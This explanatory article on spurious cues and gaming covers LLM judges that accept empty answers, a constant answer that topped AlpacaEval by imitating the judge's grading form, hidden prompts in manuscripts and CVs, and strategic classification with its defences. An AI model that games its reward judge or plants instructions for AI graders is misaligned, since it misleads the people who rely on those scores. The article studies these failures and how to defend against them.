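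Users lost little in this experiment because the two tools did the same thing. But the agents had no evidence for the claim they relied on, and anyone could make the same claim about a slow, expensive or malicious tool. The ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and Faghih and colleagues did not test whether an agent learns to avoid a tool that performs badly.

### Judges that accept empty answers

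Judges also grade models during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the kinds of answers that earn a reward more likely. When answers can take many forms, developers may use a second language model as the judge. It reads the question, the correct answer and the attempt, then decides whether the attempt is right.

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe one of their training runs that went wrong. The model stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step," so its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking these as correct.

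The training process served as the adversary here, though no person was trying to fool the judge. It had the judge score huge numbers of outputs and reinforced whatever scored well, so it could find the weakness without anyone suspecting that it existed. The openers are probably spurious cues. Correct solutions often begin with them, so a judge may have come to associate them with correctness.

Zhao and colleagues then submitted ten such empty answers, such as a single colon or a blank space, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. The table shows the share that each judge accepted as correct, both averaged over all answers and question sets and for the combination of answer and question set with the highest share.

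| Judge | Average | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Average acceptance rates understate the danger because training will settle on whatever answer is accepted most often. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted almost no empty answers on one set of general questions, but it accepted a blank space 58 percent of the time on a set of school competition problems.

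Within the Qwen2.5 family, judges with 32 and 72 billion parameters accepted more empty answers than those with 7 to 14 billion, which combined fairly low error rates with good judgement. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five votes lowered the 72-billion model's average error rate from 66.8 to 50.9 percent but raised the 7-billion model's from 12.6 to 40.4 percent.

Removing the question, so that the judge saw only the attempt and the correct answer, worked much better in mathematics. On grade-school problems, it cut the 72-billion-parameter model's rate from 87.6 percent to zero. On open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent, and a judge often needs to see the question to grade such answers fairly.

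### Repairing the judge

The team's main fix was to train the judge on examples of the trick. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong answers. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the fragments together with 160,000 ordinary grading examples. None of the ten test answers appeared among the fragments.

The repaired judge accepted 0.1 percent of empty answers on average and 2.9 percent in the worst combination. Much of the improvement came from the 160,000 ordinary examples. An earlier judge, built from the same model with only those examples, accepted 1.1 percent on average and 11.5 percent in the worst combination. Adding the fragments mainly fixed the combinations where the earlier judge still did badly. It did not make the judge noticeably harsher on real answers, and the repaired judge agreed with human graders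 about as often as the earlier one.

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) later collected a much larger pool of short, natural-looking strings that can make judges accept wrong answers. At least one string still made Zhao and colleagues' repaired judge accept a wrong answer on 2 to 10 percent of questions, depending on the question set. For general-purpose judges, that rate was over 90 percent in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set.

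Those figures describe the worst case, in which the string replaces the whole answer. When the researchers added the strings to the end of full but incorrect solutions, the Qwen and Gemma judges accepted at most 23 percent of them.

Training on the same pool can also make a judge resist such strings. Fine-tuning Qwen3-30B on strings found with related models cut its false positive rate on strings from other model families from 98.3 to about 0.5 percent. The gain carried over to real training runs. With the original judge providing rewards, 5 of 10 runs on competition mathematics and 3 of 10 on grade-school problems collapsed into producing large numbers of false positives, but none did with the fine-tuned judge. Most of the false positives in the original runs were empty answers, and their number fell from 11,594 to 74 even though the training pool consisted of strings of text.

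The repair was less effective for Omni-Judge, a specialised grader based on Llama 3. Training it on a random sample of the pool did not reduce its false positive rate on strings from other families, which went from 30.4 to 32.3 percent. Giving each of nine types of string equal weight lowered the rate to 10.0 percent, and it was 12.3 percent on almost 4,000 newly found strings. Variety in the training examples mattered more than their number, as with KataGo, which trained on some rings of stones but remained vulnerable to others.

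Tests with a fixed list of strings can miss a judge's weaknesses. Another specialised judge, general-verifier, accepted fewer than 4 percent of wrong answers in the team's test with strings from other models, but all five training runs that used it to supply rewards collapsed. The model in training exploited a different weakness. When a solution was unfinished and contained no answer, the judge would generate an answer itself and approve it. Zhao and colleagues had also measured false acceptance rates of up to 87 percent for a judge of this name, so results from fixed lists may depend heavily on the set-up.

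All these training runs used mathematics problems, and most trained a very small model. A stronger model with 7 billion parameters solved more problems and exploited the unhardened judge less, but it still received 96 to 191 false positives per run.

### A constant answer at the top of the leaderboard

Developers also use judges to rank finished models, and a high place on a public leaderboard is good advertising. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a GPT-4 model compares each candidate's answers with a reference model's answers to the same 805 requests. Such judges tend to favour longer answers, so the benchmark reports a length-corrected win rate.

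Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, entered three benchmarks with a program that ignores the request and always returns the same text. On one, its best version had a corrected win rate of 86.5 percent, compared with 57.5 percent for the best verified real model. It also matched or beat the best real models on the other two.

The details of this attack point to prompt injection rather than an extreme case of a judge rewarding style over substance. Zheng and colleagues first tried constant answers that praised themselves as, for example, accurate, relevant and complete. These had win rates below 1 percent. The successful text instead imitated the layout of the judge's grading form, so the judge failed to detect where the candidate's answer ended. It then graded a fake request with two blank answers in place of the real ones.

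Ordinary spurious cues also helped the attack. When given two blank answers, the judge tended to prefer the first, so the researchers arranged the fake form to exploit this. The length correction then raised the win rate by almost ten points, from 76.9 percent, because the response was short. As with Cylance's trusted game files, a fix for one kind of error gave an adversary something new to exploit.

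### Hidden text in papers and CVs

Some authors have tried to influence AI reviewers by hiding instructions in their own manuscripts. In July 2025, Lin found 18 manuscripts on a public preprint server with instructions in white or microscopic type that human readers could not see (*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, 2025). Most contained demands for a positive review or a recommendation to accept, and three had detailed orders to praise the paper's novelty and mention only trivial faults. The true number is probably higher, because authors could include such text in a confidential submission and delete it before posting the paper publicly.

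One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin points out that a real trap would not need to benefit the author. An instruction to review some other paper, for example, would expose the reviewer just as well.

These are clear cases of prompt injection, because the text gives the model a command. Job applicants have hidden commands in their CVs in the same way. If a screening program scores CVs by counting words such as "leadership", an applicant who adds those words in white type is exploiting a spurious cue rather than giving a command, much like a spammer who adds friendly words to an advertisement. Hidden white text is an old method of misleading search engines, and *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) reports that it has turned up in a US court filing.

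Newer models differ widely in how well they resist hidden commands. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models' reviews of 898 papers from two leading AI conferences, with and without a hidden command to be positive. It looked at papers that a model had originally scored below 8 out of 10.

| Reviewer | Papers whose score rose | Papers that reached 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
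| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.7% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.9% | 56.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.5% | 1.8% |

The last column makes GPT-5.4 look somewhat more resistant than it is, because it rarely gave any paper an 8. But its scores also rose much less often, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was about as resistant. Not every new model improved, since Gemini 3 Flash was no more resistant than its predecessor.

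An AI reviewer that resists commands may still be swayed by cues that contain no command. In this study, clarity made up only a small share of GPT-5.4's criticism, 15 percentage points less than in human reviews, and several other models criticized reproducibility more than human reviewers did. An author who knew this could spend less time on clear writing and more on a long appendix of settings. ICLR, one of the two conferences, now treats hidden instructions as research misconduct, but such a rule does not cover an appendix that anyone can read.

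## People who adapt to a scoring rule

An author who writes a long appendix because AI reviewers seem to reward it is adapting to a scoring rule, and so is a loan applicant who tidies up a bank account before applying. Research on "strategic classification" assumes that such people change their features only when a more favorable decision is worth the effort. If that is roughly right, the designer of a rule can predict how people will respond and plan for it.

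The standard model of how people adapt to a scoring rule comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). It opens with the finding that children with more books at home do better at school. If a school starts to admit children by the number of books at home, parents can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

The model is a game with two moves. An institution publishes a rule $f$. A person with features $x$ then chooses new features $x'$ to maximise

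$$f(x') - c(x, x')$$

where $f(x')$ is what the resulting decision is worth to the person and $c(x, x')$ is the cost of the change. Someone the rule already accepts has no reason to change. Someone it rejects looks for the cheapest change that would get them accepted, and makes it if it costs less than acceptance is worth. The institution wants its decisions to be right about people as they were before they changed anything.

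Someone who adapts to a scoring rule is a milder adversary than the one in the definition of worst-case risk, because they want a favourable decision rather than an error. An applicant who deserves a loan and gets it does not harm the lender, even if they polished their application.

### A loan example

Suppose a bank scores applicants from 1 to 10 by how much money passes through their accounts, and 100 people apply at each score. Those with a natural score of 6 or more will repay, and the rest will default. Applicants can raise their scores by moving money back and forth between accounts, which costs $10 per point in fees and effort and doesn't affect whether they repay. The loan is worth $25 to each applicant, so they will add at most two points.

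| Natural score | Repays? | If the cutoff is 6 | If the cutoff is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | No | Stay put, rejected | Stay put, rejected |
| 4–5 | No | Pay $20 or $10, accepted | Stay put, rejected |
| 6–7 | Yes | Stay put, accepted | Pay $20 or $10, accepted |
| 8–10 | Yes | Stay put, accepted | Stay put, accepted |
| Wrong decisions | | 20% | 0% |

On records from before anyone knew the rule, a cutoff of 6 makes no errors, while a cutoff of 8 rejects 200 people who repaid. A bank that tested both cutoffs on those records would choose 6, even though 8 works better once applicants know the rule.

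Raising the cutoff works perfectly here only because every applicant pays the same price per point. Suppose half of them pay $20 per point instead, and so can afford only one. A cutoff of 8 now rejects applicants in that half with a natural score of 6, who would have repaid. A cutoff of 7 accepts applicants in the other half with a natural score of 5, who will default. Either way, 5 percent of decisions are wrong, and no other cutoff does better.

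With many features, finding the best rule can be hard even for an institution that knows everyone's costs. Hardt and colleagues gave an efficient method for a class of simple costs that includes the $10 per point above. They also proved that for general costs even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even a locally best rule cannot be found in reasonable time unless the problem classes P and PLS are the same.

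A rule that accounts for gaming imperfectly can still beat one that ignores it. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of how hard each change would be for a spammer. It outperformed a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the estimate was substantially wrong.

### Gaming and improvement

In the loan example, the extra points change nothing about the applicant. If people raised their scores by earning more, some who would have defaulted might repay, and the bank would want to encourage them. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, drew the line between the two by asking what happens to the true outcome $Y$. They define the improvement that a rule $f$ brings about as

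$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[Y \text{ after people respond to } f] - \mathbb{E}[Y]$$

If this is positive, the rule encourages improvement. Otherwise, it encourages gaming, which means changing a feature in a way that improves the model's output but not the true outcome.

Miller and colleagues' running example is a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who contribute more to impress the company will also become more skilled. But if skilled engineers merely happen to contribute more, extra contributions will raise an applicant's score without improving their skill. Both explanations fit the same data on past applicants. Intuition can also mislead. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality doesn't raise productivity, though it sounds as if it would.

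They proved that a designer cannot avoid this problem. Suppose a method could take data and how hard each feature is to change, and always either find a rule that encourages improvement or correctly report that none exists. Someone could then test whether contributions cause skill or skill causes contributions by giving the method a case in which people can change only their contributions. The method would find a rule if contributions cause skill, and would report that none exists if skill causes contributions, because changing contributions would then have no effect on skill. Repeating this test for every pair of directly linked variables would reveal the direction of every link. Observational data cannot settle those directions in general, so no such method can work from observational data alone.

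The proof assumes that people can always raise an outcome, on average, by changing one of its causes. It does not rule out good incentives. The company could get the missing causal knowledge by paying a random group of engineers to contribute more and then testing their skill.

Avoiding non-causal features is neither a complete answer nor always necessary. A test score does not cause knowledge, yet a school that rewards test scores may get its pupils to study. Let $a$ be a pupil's extra study and $b$ the rise in their score, and let the cost be

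$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(k_1 a^2 + 2m\,ab + k_2 b^2\right)$$

With the parameters scaled so that $k_1 k_2 - m^2 = 1$, a pupil who gains one unit of reward per point does best to set $a = -m$. If $m$ is negative, meaning that studying makes a higher score easier to reach, pupils study more and learn more. If $m$ is zero, they raise their scores in other ways, such as memorising old answers, and learn nothing.

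*Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) objects that calling an observed feature causal or non-causal can be meaningless, because people often change the feature by acting on something the institution cannot observe. An applicant's record of contributions may grow because they practised or because they paid someone else to write the code, and the company sees the same record either way.

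### Rules that use only causal features

Hardt and colleagues' model holds the true outcome fixed. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) dropped that assumption, so that a classifier has to anticipate both how people change their features and how those changes affect the outcome. António Góis, Sophia Günlük and colleagues, in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, asked when an institution in this position should ignore every feature that isn't a cause. Their causal graph has four variables:

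$$X_c \rightarrow Y \leftarrow U \rightarrow X_s$$

For a loan, $Y$ is repayment, $X_c$ is income, $X_s$ is education and $U$ is family background, which the bank cannot observe. Education predicts repayment only because family background affects both.

Suppose applicants without family money repay if they earn at least $40,000, and applicants with family money repay if they earn at least $30,000. Between those incomes, the bank cannot tell from income who will repay. It sets the cutoff at $40,000, which looks too strict on past data because it turns away people with family money who would have repaid. But if everyone can raise their income by up to $10,000 to get the loan, the applicants between the two incomes will move up to $40,000, where everyone repays. Anyone still below the cutoff started below $30,000 and would default, so the bank is right to reject them. The bank then makes no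 errors, even if applicants can raise their incomes further, because anyone else who reaches the cutoff will also repay.

A bank that also used education would make fewer mistakes on past data, since education is a sign of family money. But if buying a certificate is easier than earning more, applicants will buy one, get the loan and default.

Góis and colleagues proved that a zero-error rule of this kind exists under several assumptions:

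- Income and family background together determine repayment, with no role for luck.
- Family background matters only within a limited range of incomes, and everyone in that range can afford to leave it.
- A higher income never turns someone who would repay into someone who would default.
- People know the rule and take the cheapest route to approval, with costs that depend only on how far they move.

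The assumption about budgets is easy to break. If applicants can raise their incomes by only $5,000, those who earn between $30,000 and $35,000 stay where they are, and the bank wrongly rejects the ones with family money. The bank also has to know where the uncertain range ends, and past data may not show this clearly.

When luck matters as well, no rule can reach zero error. An applicant with a good income may fall ill and default. Góis and colleagues split the loss of a classifier trained on past data into three parts:

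$$\text{loss} = \text{missing information} + \text{transfer error} + \text{chance}$$

The loss here is cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A classifier that uses only income lacks the information about family background that education carries, but it has no transfer error. Its total loss is at most $H(U) + H(Y \mid X)$, the uncertainty about family background plus the uncertainty about repayment given the features. A classifier that uses both income and education has more information, but it has transfer error when people change their education and the old link between education and repayment breaks, and its total loss has no such limit.

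The guarantee can be weak in practice. If family background is as uncertain as a coin toss, $H(U)$ alone is one bit, and a model that predicts 50 percent for everybody has a loss of one bit. The limit helps a lender by ruling out a disaster, but it doesn't ensure that the classifier is useful.

In simulations, the best linear rule gave the non-causal feature less weight as people's budgets grew, and eventually none. Rules that used both features also did badly when people's budgets were larger than the designer had planned for. The simulated people knew the rule and responded to it perfectly, but real applicants may do neither.

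### A field experiment in Kenya

Many lenders in Kenya decide on small loans by analysing how applicants use their phones. About 27 percent of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding in 2018. Borrowers have learned to game the scores. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that one fraudster had used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished.

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested whether a lender could plan for people adapting to its scoring rule. They have since revised the analysis and retitled it *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025). Its 2026 online appendix is on the American Economic Association's website.

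The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. Financial regulations prevented the team from making real loans, so the app paid people for looking like a certain type of person. Each week it offered every participant a "challenge" of one of three kinds:

- In control weeks, participants received a fixed payment and had no reason to change their behaviour.
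- Simple challenges paid for a single behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call.
- Complex challenges paid up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that the participant was, say, a high earner. Some participants knew only the target, while others also saw the formula and a calculator with sliders.

**Measuring the costs.** The simple challenges showed how hard each behaviour was to change. Suppose that someone naturally makes $x_0$ calls a week, that each call earns $\beta$ cents, and that changing the number to $x$ costs $\tfrac{1}{2}c(x - x_0)^2$. They do best by choosing

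$$x = x_0 + \frac{\beta}{c}$$

so the size of the response reveals $c$. The table gives the 2025 estimates for some behaviours, with the weekly change that they imply for a payment of one cent per action.

| Behaviour | Estimated $c$ | Extra actions per week at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
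| Getting texts from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts are cheap to send, and calls cost more. Receiving more messages or calls requires another person's help. More complex measures, such as how much the number of texts varied from day to day, were even harder to change.

**Using the costs.** A standard method picks the rule that best fits people's natural behaviour. The team's method picks the rule that will fit best after people have responded to it. With one feature, it chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to minimise

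$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(y_i - \alpha - \beta\left(x_i + \frac{\beta}{c_i}\right)\right)^2\right]$$

where $y_i$ is the correct payment for person $i$, $x_i$ is their natural behaviour and $c_i$ is their own cost. If everyone had the same cost, they would all shift by the same amount, and the constant $\alpha$ would absorb it. As in the loan example, the damage comes from differences between people. Participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

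The standard rule for spotting high earners added 0.625 cents for each call made, took off 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.065 cents for each text received. The new rule added slightly less for each call, 0.542 cents, and took off only 0.107 cents for each text sent. It ignored texts received and instead took off 0.121 cents for each evening text, a count that was somewhat harder to manipulate.

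The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in dollars per weekly payment across all targets in the 2025 analysis.

| Condition | Standard rule | Rule that allows for costs |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, no incentive | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Rule in use but secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Rule disclosed, as the model predicted | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Rule disclosed, as measured | 4.64 | 4.13 |

The standard rule performed 2 percent better in the control weeks, so a company that tested both rules on those weeks would prefer it. Once participants knew the rules, the other rule had an 11 percent lower error.

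Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23 percent. The new rule's error after disclosure was 9.3 percent above that of the secret standard rule, or about 8 percent in the 2020 analysis, which covered fewer targets. The 2025 figures of 23 and 9.3 percent have standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points, so the new rule's benefit is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. Compared with its own secret version, the new rule's error rose by 11 percent after disclosure.

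The model's prediction for the new rule was close, but it overestimated the harm to the standard rule, predicting an error of $7.78 when the true figure was $4.64. Participants may have been less skilled or less motivated than the model assumed, and caps on the payments may have limited the harm.

Other features of the experiment limit what a lender can infer from it. Phone use explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income, so the rules were poor predictors before anyone gamed them, and gaming could reduce the accuracy of a better rule by more. For the income target alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules was smaller than its margin of error. Each challenge lasted less than a week and paid at most about $10, whereas a professional fraudster has months to learn and much more to gain. The rules were linear and used at most three behaviours, to keep them readable on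 a small screen.

Such an experiment is expensive, so the team also asked people hypothetical questions about how they would respond to payments. According to the 2026 appendix, the answers implied that changing the number of calls was only slightly harder than changing the number of texts, while the experiment had found it about 14 times as hard. A rule based on the survey would still have achieved about four-fifths of the predicted gain in accuracy under disclosure for the income target, but none for the intelligence target. A survey may therefore be a reasonable start for a lender with no better data, but not a replacement for measuring what people do.

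### Secrecy and the right to an explanation

Many companies would rather keep a rule secret than redesign it. In Kenya, secrecy worked in the short run. When participants knew only the target, 38.5 percent of the measured changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4 percent when they knew the formula. People told to act like high earners made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the reverse of what the rule rewarded, though these changes could be due to chance.

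But a secret rule can leak, and Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often learn a rule from its decisions, as the fraudster with 30 SIM cards did. Secrecy also conflicts with a growing demand for explanations. Björkegren and colleagues note that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems. A rule that accounts for manipulation eases this conflict. In the experiment, it did at least as well as the standard rule when both were secret, so a lender gives up little by adopting it before a leak or a court order makes it necessary.

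Companies that rely on secrecy usually retrain their rules as behaviour changes, which can fail badly. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case in which manipulation matters a lot. A standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 once people responded to it. After retraining on the new behaviour, the error was 1.9 on the training data and 1,491 in use. Repeated retraining kept switching between two kinds of rule and had not settled after 1,000 rounds. At every round, the rule looked good on the data that the company had. The rule that allowed for manipulation costs had an error of about 7 both in training and in use. In the 2020 version of the paper, retraining on all past data instead of only the latest round eventually did almost as well, but took about 1,000 rounds.

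Before disclosing its scoring rule, a lender may want to know how much accuracy it would lose. The team's method can estimate this from how hard each behaviour is to change, without revealing the rule. The 2020 analysis predicted that moving from the secret standard rule to the disclosed new one would raise the error by at most 4 percent, but the measured increase was 8 percent. The estimate was of the right order of magnitude, but a regulator should not treat it as a firm upper limit.

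An institution can also disclose its scoring rule partially. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) models people who have only a rough idea of which rule is in use, and an institution that can narrow the possibilities by announcing a set of rules that includes the real one. Choosing the best set is NP-hard in general, so an institution cannot count on finding the best compromise between openness and accuracy.

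### When manipulation is informative

A rule that discourages all manipulation can lose useful information. Suppose a company wants to hire people with technical skills and scores them on their phone use. In a study in Kenya, participants who reported strong technical skills found it about 9 percent easier to change their behaviour. The people who game the company's score most would then tend to be the ones it wants, so gaming would make the score more accurate. Where the training data reveal such a pattern, Björkegren and colleagues' method gives more weight to behaviours that suitable people find easy to change. Gaming does harm if the people who find it easiest are those the institution wants to avoid.

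Detecting manipulation can also help referees judge a paper's quality. *Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?* models authors who hide instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. If the AI reviews are poor and detection is moderately likely, only authors of weak papers take the risk. Catching a hidden instruction then indicates that the paper is weak, and referees respond by doing some of the reviewing themselves. This result is theoretical, and the 18 manuscripts found in 2025 do not show whether real authors behave this way.

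### Who pays for a stricter rule

In the original loan example, raising the cutoff from 6 to 8 removed every error but shifted the cost of adapting from applicants who would default to applicants who would repay. Applicants spent $3,000 in total on extra points under either cutoff, but under the higher one they spent it to get loans they already deserved. When points cost some people twice as much, those people also lost loans they would have repaid.

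Smitha Milli and colleagues studied this burden in a 2019 paper on the social cost of strategic classification. According to Góis and colleagues' summary of the result, an institution that anticipates gaming makes the people it scores worse off when their features have no causal effect on the outcome. A stricter rule can only make those people put in more effort to get a loan or prevent them from getting one.

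Góis and colleagues argue that the conclusion can change when features do affect the outcome and people count the long-term cost of a bad decision, such as losing a home after defaulting on the loan. Suppose that a stricter rule leads ten applicants who would have gamed the old rule and defaulted to raise their incomes and repay. Another ten who would have gamed it and defaulted now get no loan. Everyone else gets the same decision as before, and applicants' total spending on adaptation rises by $100. If a loan is worth $25, the lost loans cost applicants $250, but 20 of them avoid a default. As a group, they are better off if a default costs more than

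$$\frac{100 + 10 \times 25}{20} = \$17.50$$

which is less than the loan was worth to them. The calculation adds up gains and losses across people, though, and the extra $100 may come from applicants who would have repaid under either rule.

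## Defences and what they cost

A stricter cutoff is one of several possible defences, and the others have drawbacks too. An adversary can exploit a spurious cue only if the model has learned it and the adversary can discover it, change it and benefit from the result. A defender can intervene at any of these four steps.

Suppose that the duck seller spends $S$ to find a misleading background and can use it in $n$ listings before it stops working. Each listing costs $c$ to stage, gets past the classifier with probability $p$ and then earns $v$. The seller's profit is

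$$n(pv - c) - S$$

Suppose a seller spends $300 searching for a background that then works for 100 listings. Each listing costs $1 to stage and has a 40 percent chance of earning $20, so the expected profit is $400. Different training lowers the success rate, secrecy makes the search more expensive, and checks on photographs raise the cost of staging. Audits and fines reduce what a success is worth. A defence that makes the profit negative can deter a seller who only wants money, even though some attacks would still work.

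### Training on the worst group

Standard training minimises the average error, so the 56 photographs of waterbirds on land have little influence on it. Sagawa and colleagues instead divided the training examples into groups, one for each combination of label and cue, and trained the network to do well on whichever group it handled worst. This method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), chooses the model's parameters $\theta$ to achieve

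$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat{P}_g}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

where $\hat{P}_g$ is the set of training examples in group $g$. No mixture of the groups can have a higher average error than the worst group has alone. The error therefore stays within that limit even if every seller switches to land backgrounds, as long as their photographs resemble the ones in the group.

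Large networks can memorise their training data, which leaves almost no training error in any group for group DRO to correct. On photographs of celebrities, where the label was hair colour and the cue was gender, worst-group accuracy was 41.1 percent with or without group DRO. Group DRO worked once Sagawa and colleagues kept the network from memorising, for instance by stopping training early.

| Task | Standard training, average | Standard training, worst group | Group DRO with early stopping, average | Group DRO with early stopping, worst group |
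|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| Whether two sentences contradict each other | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

On the bird images, group DRO with a strong penalty on large weights reduced average accuracy less, giving 84.6 percent on the worst group and 96.6 percent on average. But early stopping without group DRO cut worst-group accuracy to 6.7 percent, because the network no longer memorised the rare exceptions and nothing else in its training pushed it to classify them correctly.

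The main drawback of group DRO is that every training example must be labelled with the cue's value. A program can do this for the sentence task, where the cue is a word such as "never", but many other cues need a person to label them. Some methods need group labels only for the validation data, which developers set aside to choose a model's settings, and others need none. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) compares all three types. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026), an automated labelling tool performed poorly on complex features and very rare groups, and the validation data contained too few rare examples to choose settings reliably.

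An adversary can respond by looking for unusual examples within a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that leading methods of this kind fail badly when the distribution within the minority group shifts, even if the only change is how the same data is split. A seller could therefore try land backgrounds unlike those in the training set.

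An adversary can also use a cue that the labels leave out. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) tested Group DRO on synthetic data with conflicting cues, several labelled groups and one unlabelled group. The method did worse than standard training on the unlabelled group, and the harm grew with that group's size.

### Randomising the cue

A defender who knows the cue and can edit it can break its link to the label in the training data. Training on random backgrounds did this for everyday objects but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) used an image generator to redraw each object's surroundings, trained the network to represent all versions of an object alike, and then applied group DRO. The network reached 92.5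 percent accuracy on the group of birds it classified worst.

Breaking the link between a spurious cue and a task in only some of the training examples may be enough to stop a model from relying on the cue. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), AI agents learned to run needless searches on mathematics problems when a formatting tag appeared in the prompt. They clearly did this when the tag accompanied the search task in at least 80 percent of training examples, but the behaviour largely disappeared at 70 percent or below. This threshold may not hold for other cues. Rewarding the agents for using tools only when necessary also brought the needless searches close to zero, without reducing accuracy.

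Randomisation covers only the features the defender edits. If a classifier has learned to ignore backgrounds but still relies on a watermark, the seller can change the watermark.

### Counterexamples

A defender who does not know the cue can let the model reveal it. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, developed a method called counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which has four steps:

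1. An image generator alters a training image until the classifier changes its answer.
2. A "teacher", who can be a person or another model, judges whether the true answer has changed too.
3. The altered image joins the training data with the label that the teacher considers right.
4. The classifier trains on the enlarged data, and the cycle repeats.

If the generator changes the classifier's prediction from "waterbird" to "landbird" by replacing a lake with grass, the teacher sees that the bird is the same. Training on the new image teaches the classifier that waterbirds can appear on grass. The teacher has to recognise birds but doesn't need to suspect that the classifier relies on backgrounds.

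The table gives the average accuracy over four groups, made up of examples with and without the cue in each of two classes. The first four datasets had 1,000 training examples and a very strong link between cue and label.

| Task (cue) | Original model | Group DRO | Best other method | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 51.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling (copyright tag) | 51.3% | 56.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
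| Blond hair (gender) | 72.7% | 73.0% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue images (hospital) | 55.3% | 72.6% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Type of ovarian follicle (size) | 65.9% | 79.2% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD came first on four of the five tasks, even though the competing methods had perfect group labels. But in most experiments, CFKD had the advantage of a teacher model trained on data without the spurious correlation, which a company with this problem would rarely have. Bender and colleagues tested a human teacher only on the squares, with a weaker cue, and that teacher also improved the model. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier to guessing. Delzer and Bender also found CFKD the most consistently effective method, though both had helped to develop it.

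The image generator limits what the method can find. With one older generator, the classifier did not improve on the squares or the tissue images. An adversary can look for cues that the generator never changes. The scores are also averages over groups, so they may hide a group that an adversary could still exploit.

*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that training on realistic altered images raised worst-group accuracy on the bird dataset by 12 percent over standard training.

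### Pruning what clean data never uses

A company that downloads a model may have neither its training data nor any example of the cue. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed weakening whatever parts of the network the company's own clean data does not activate. In the simplest version, they multiply the output $a_i$ of each unit in the network by

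$$c_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2] + \lambda}$$

where the average runs over the clean data and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pruning. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a unit whose average squared output is 1 keeps 91 percent of its signal. A unit that responds to copyright tags, and so has an average of 0.001 on images without tags, keeps 1 percent. A more refined version prunes combinations of units, because one unit may serve both a valid rule and a spurious one.

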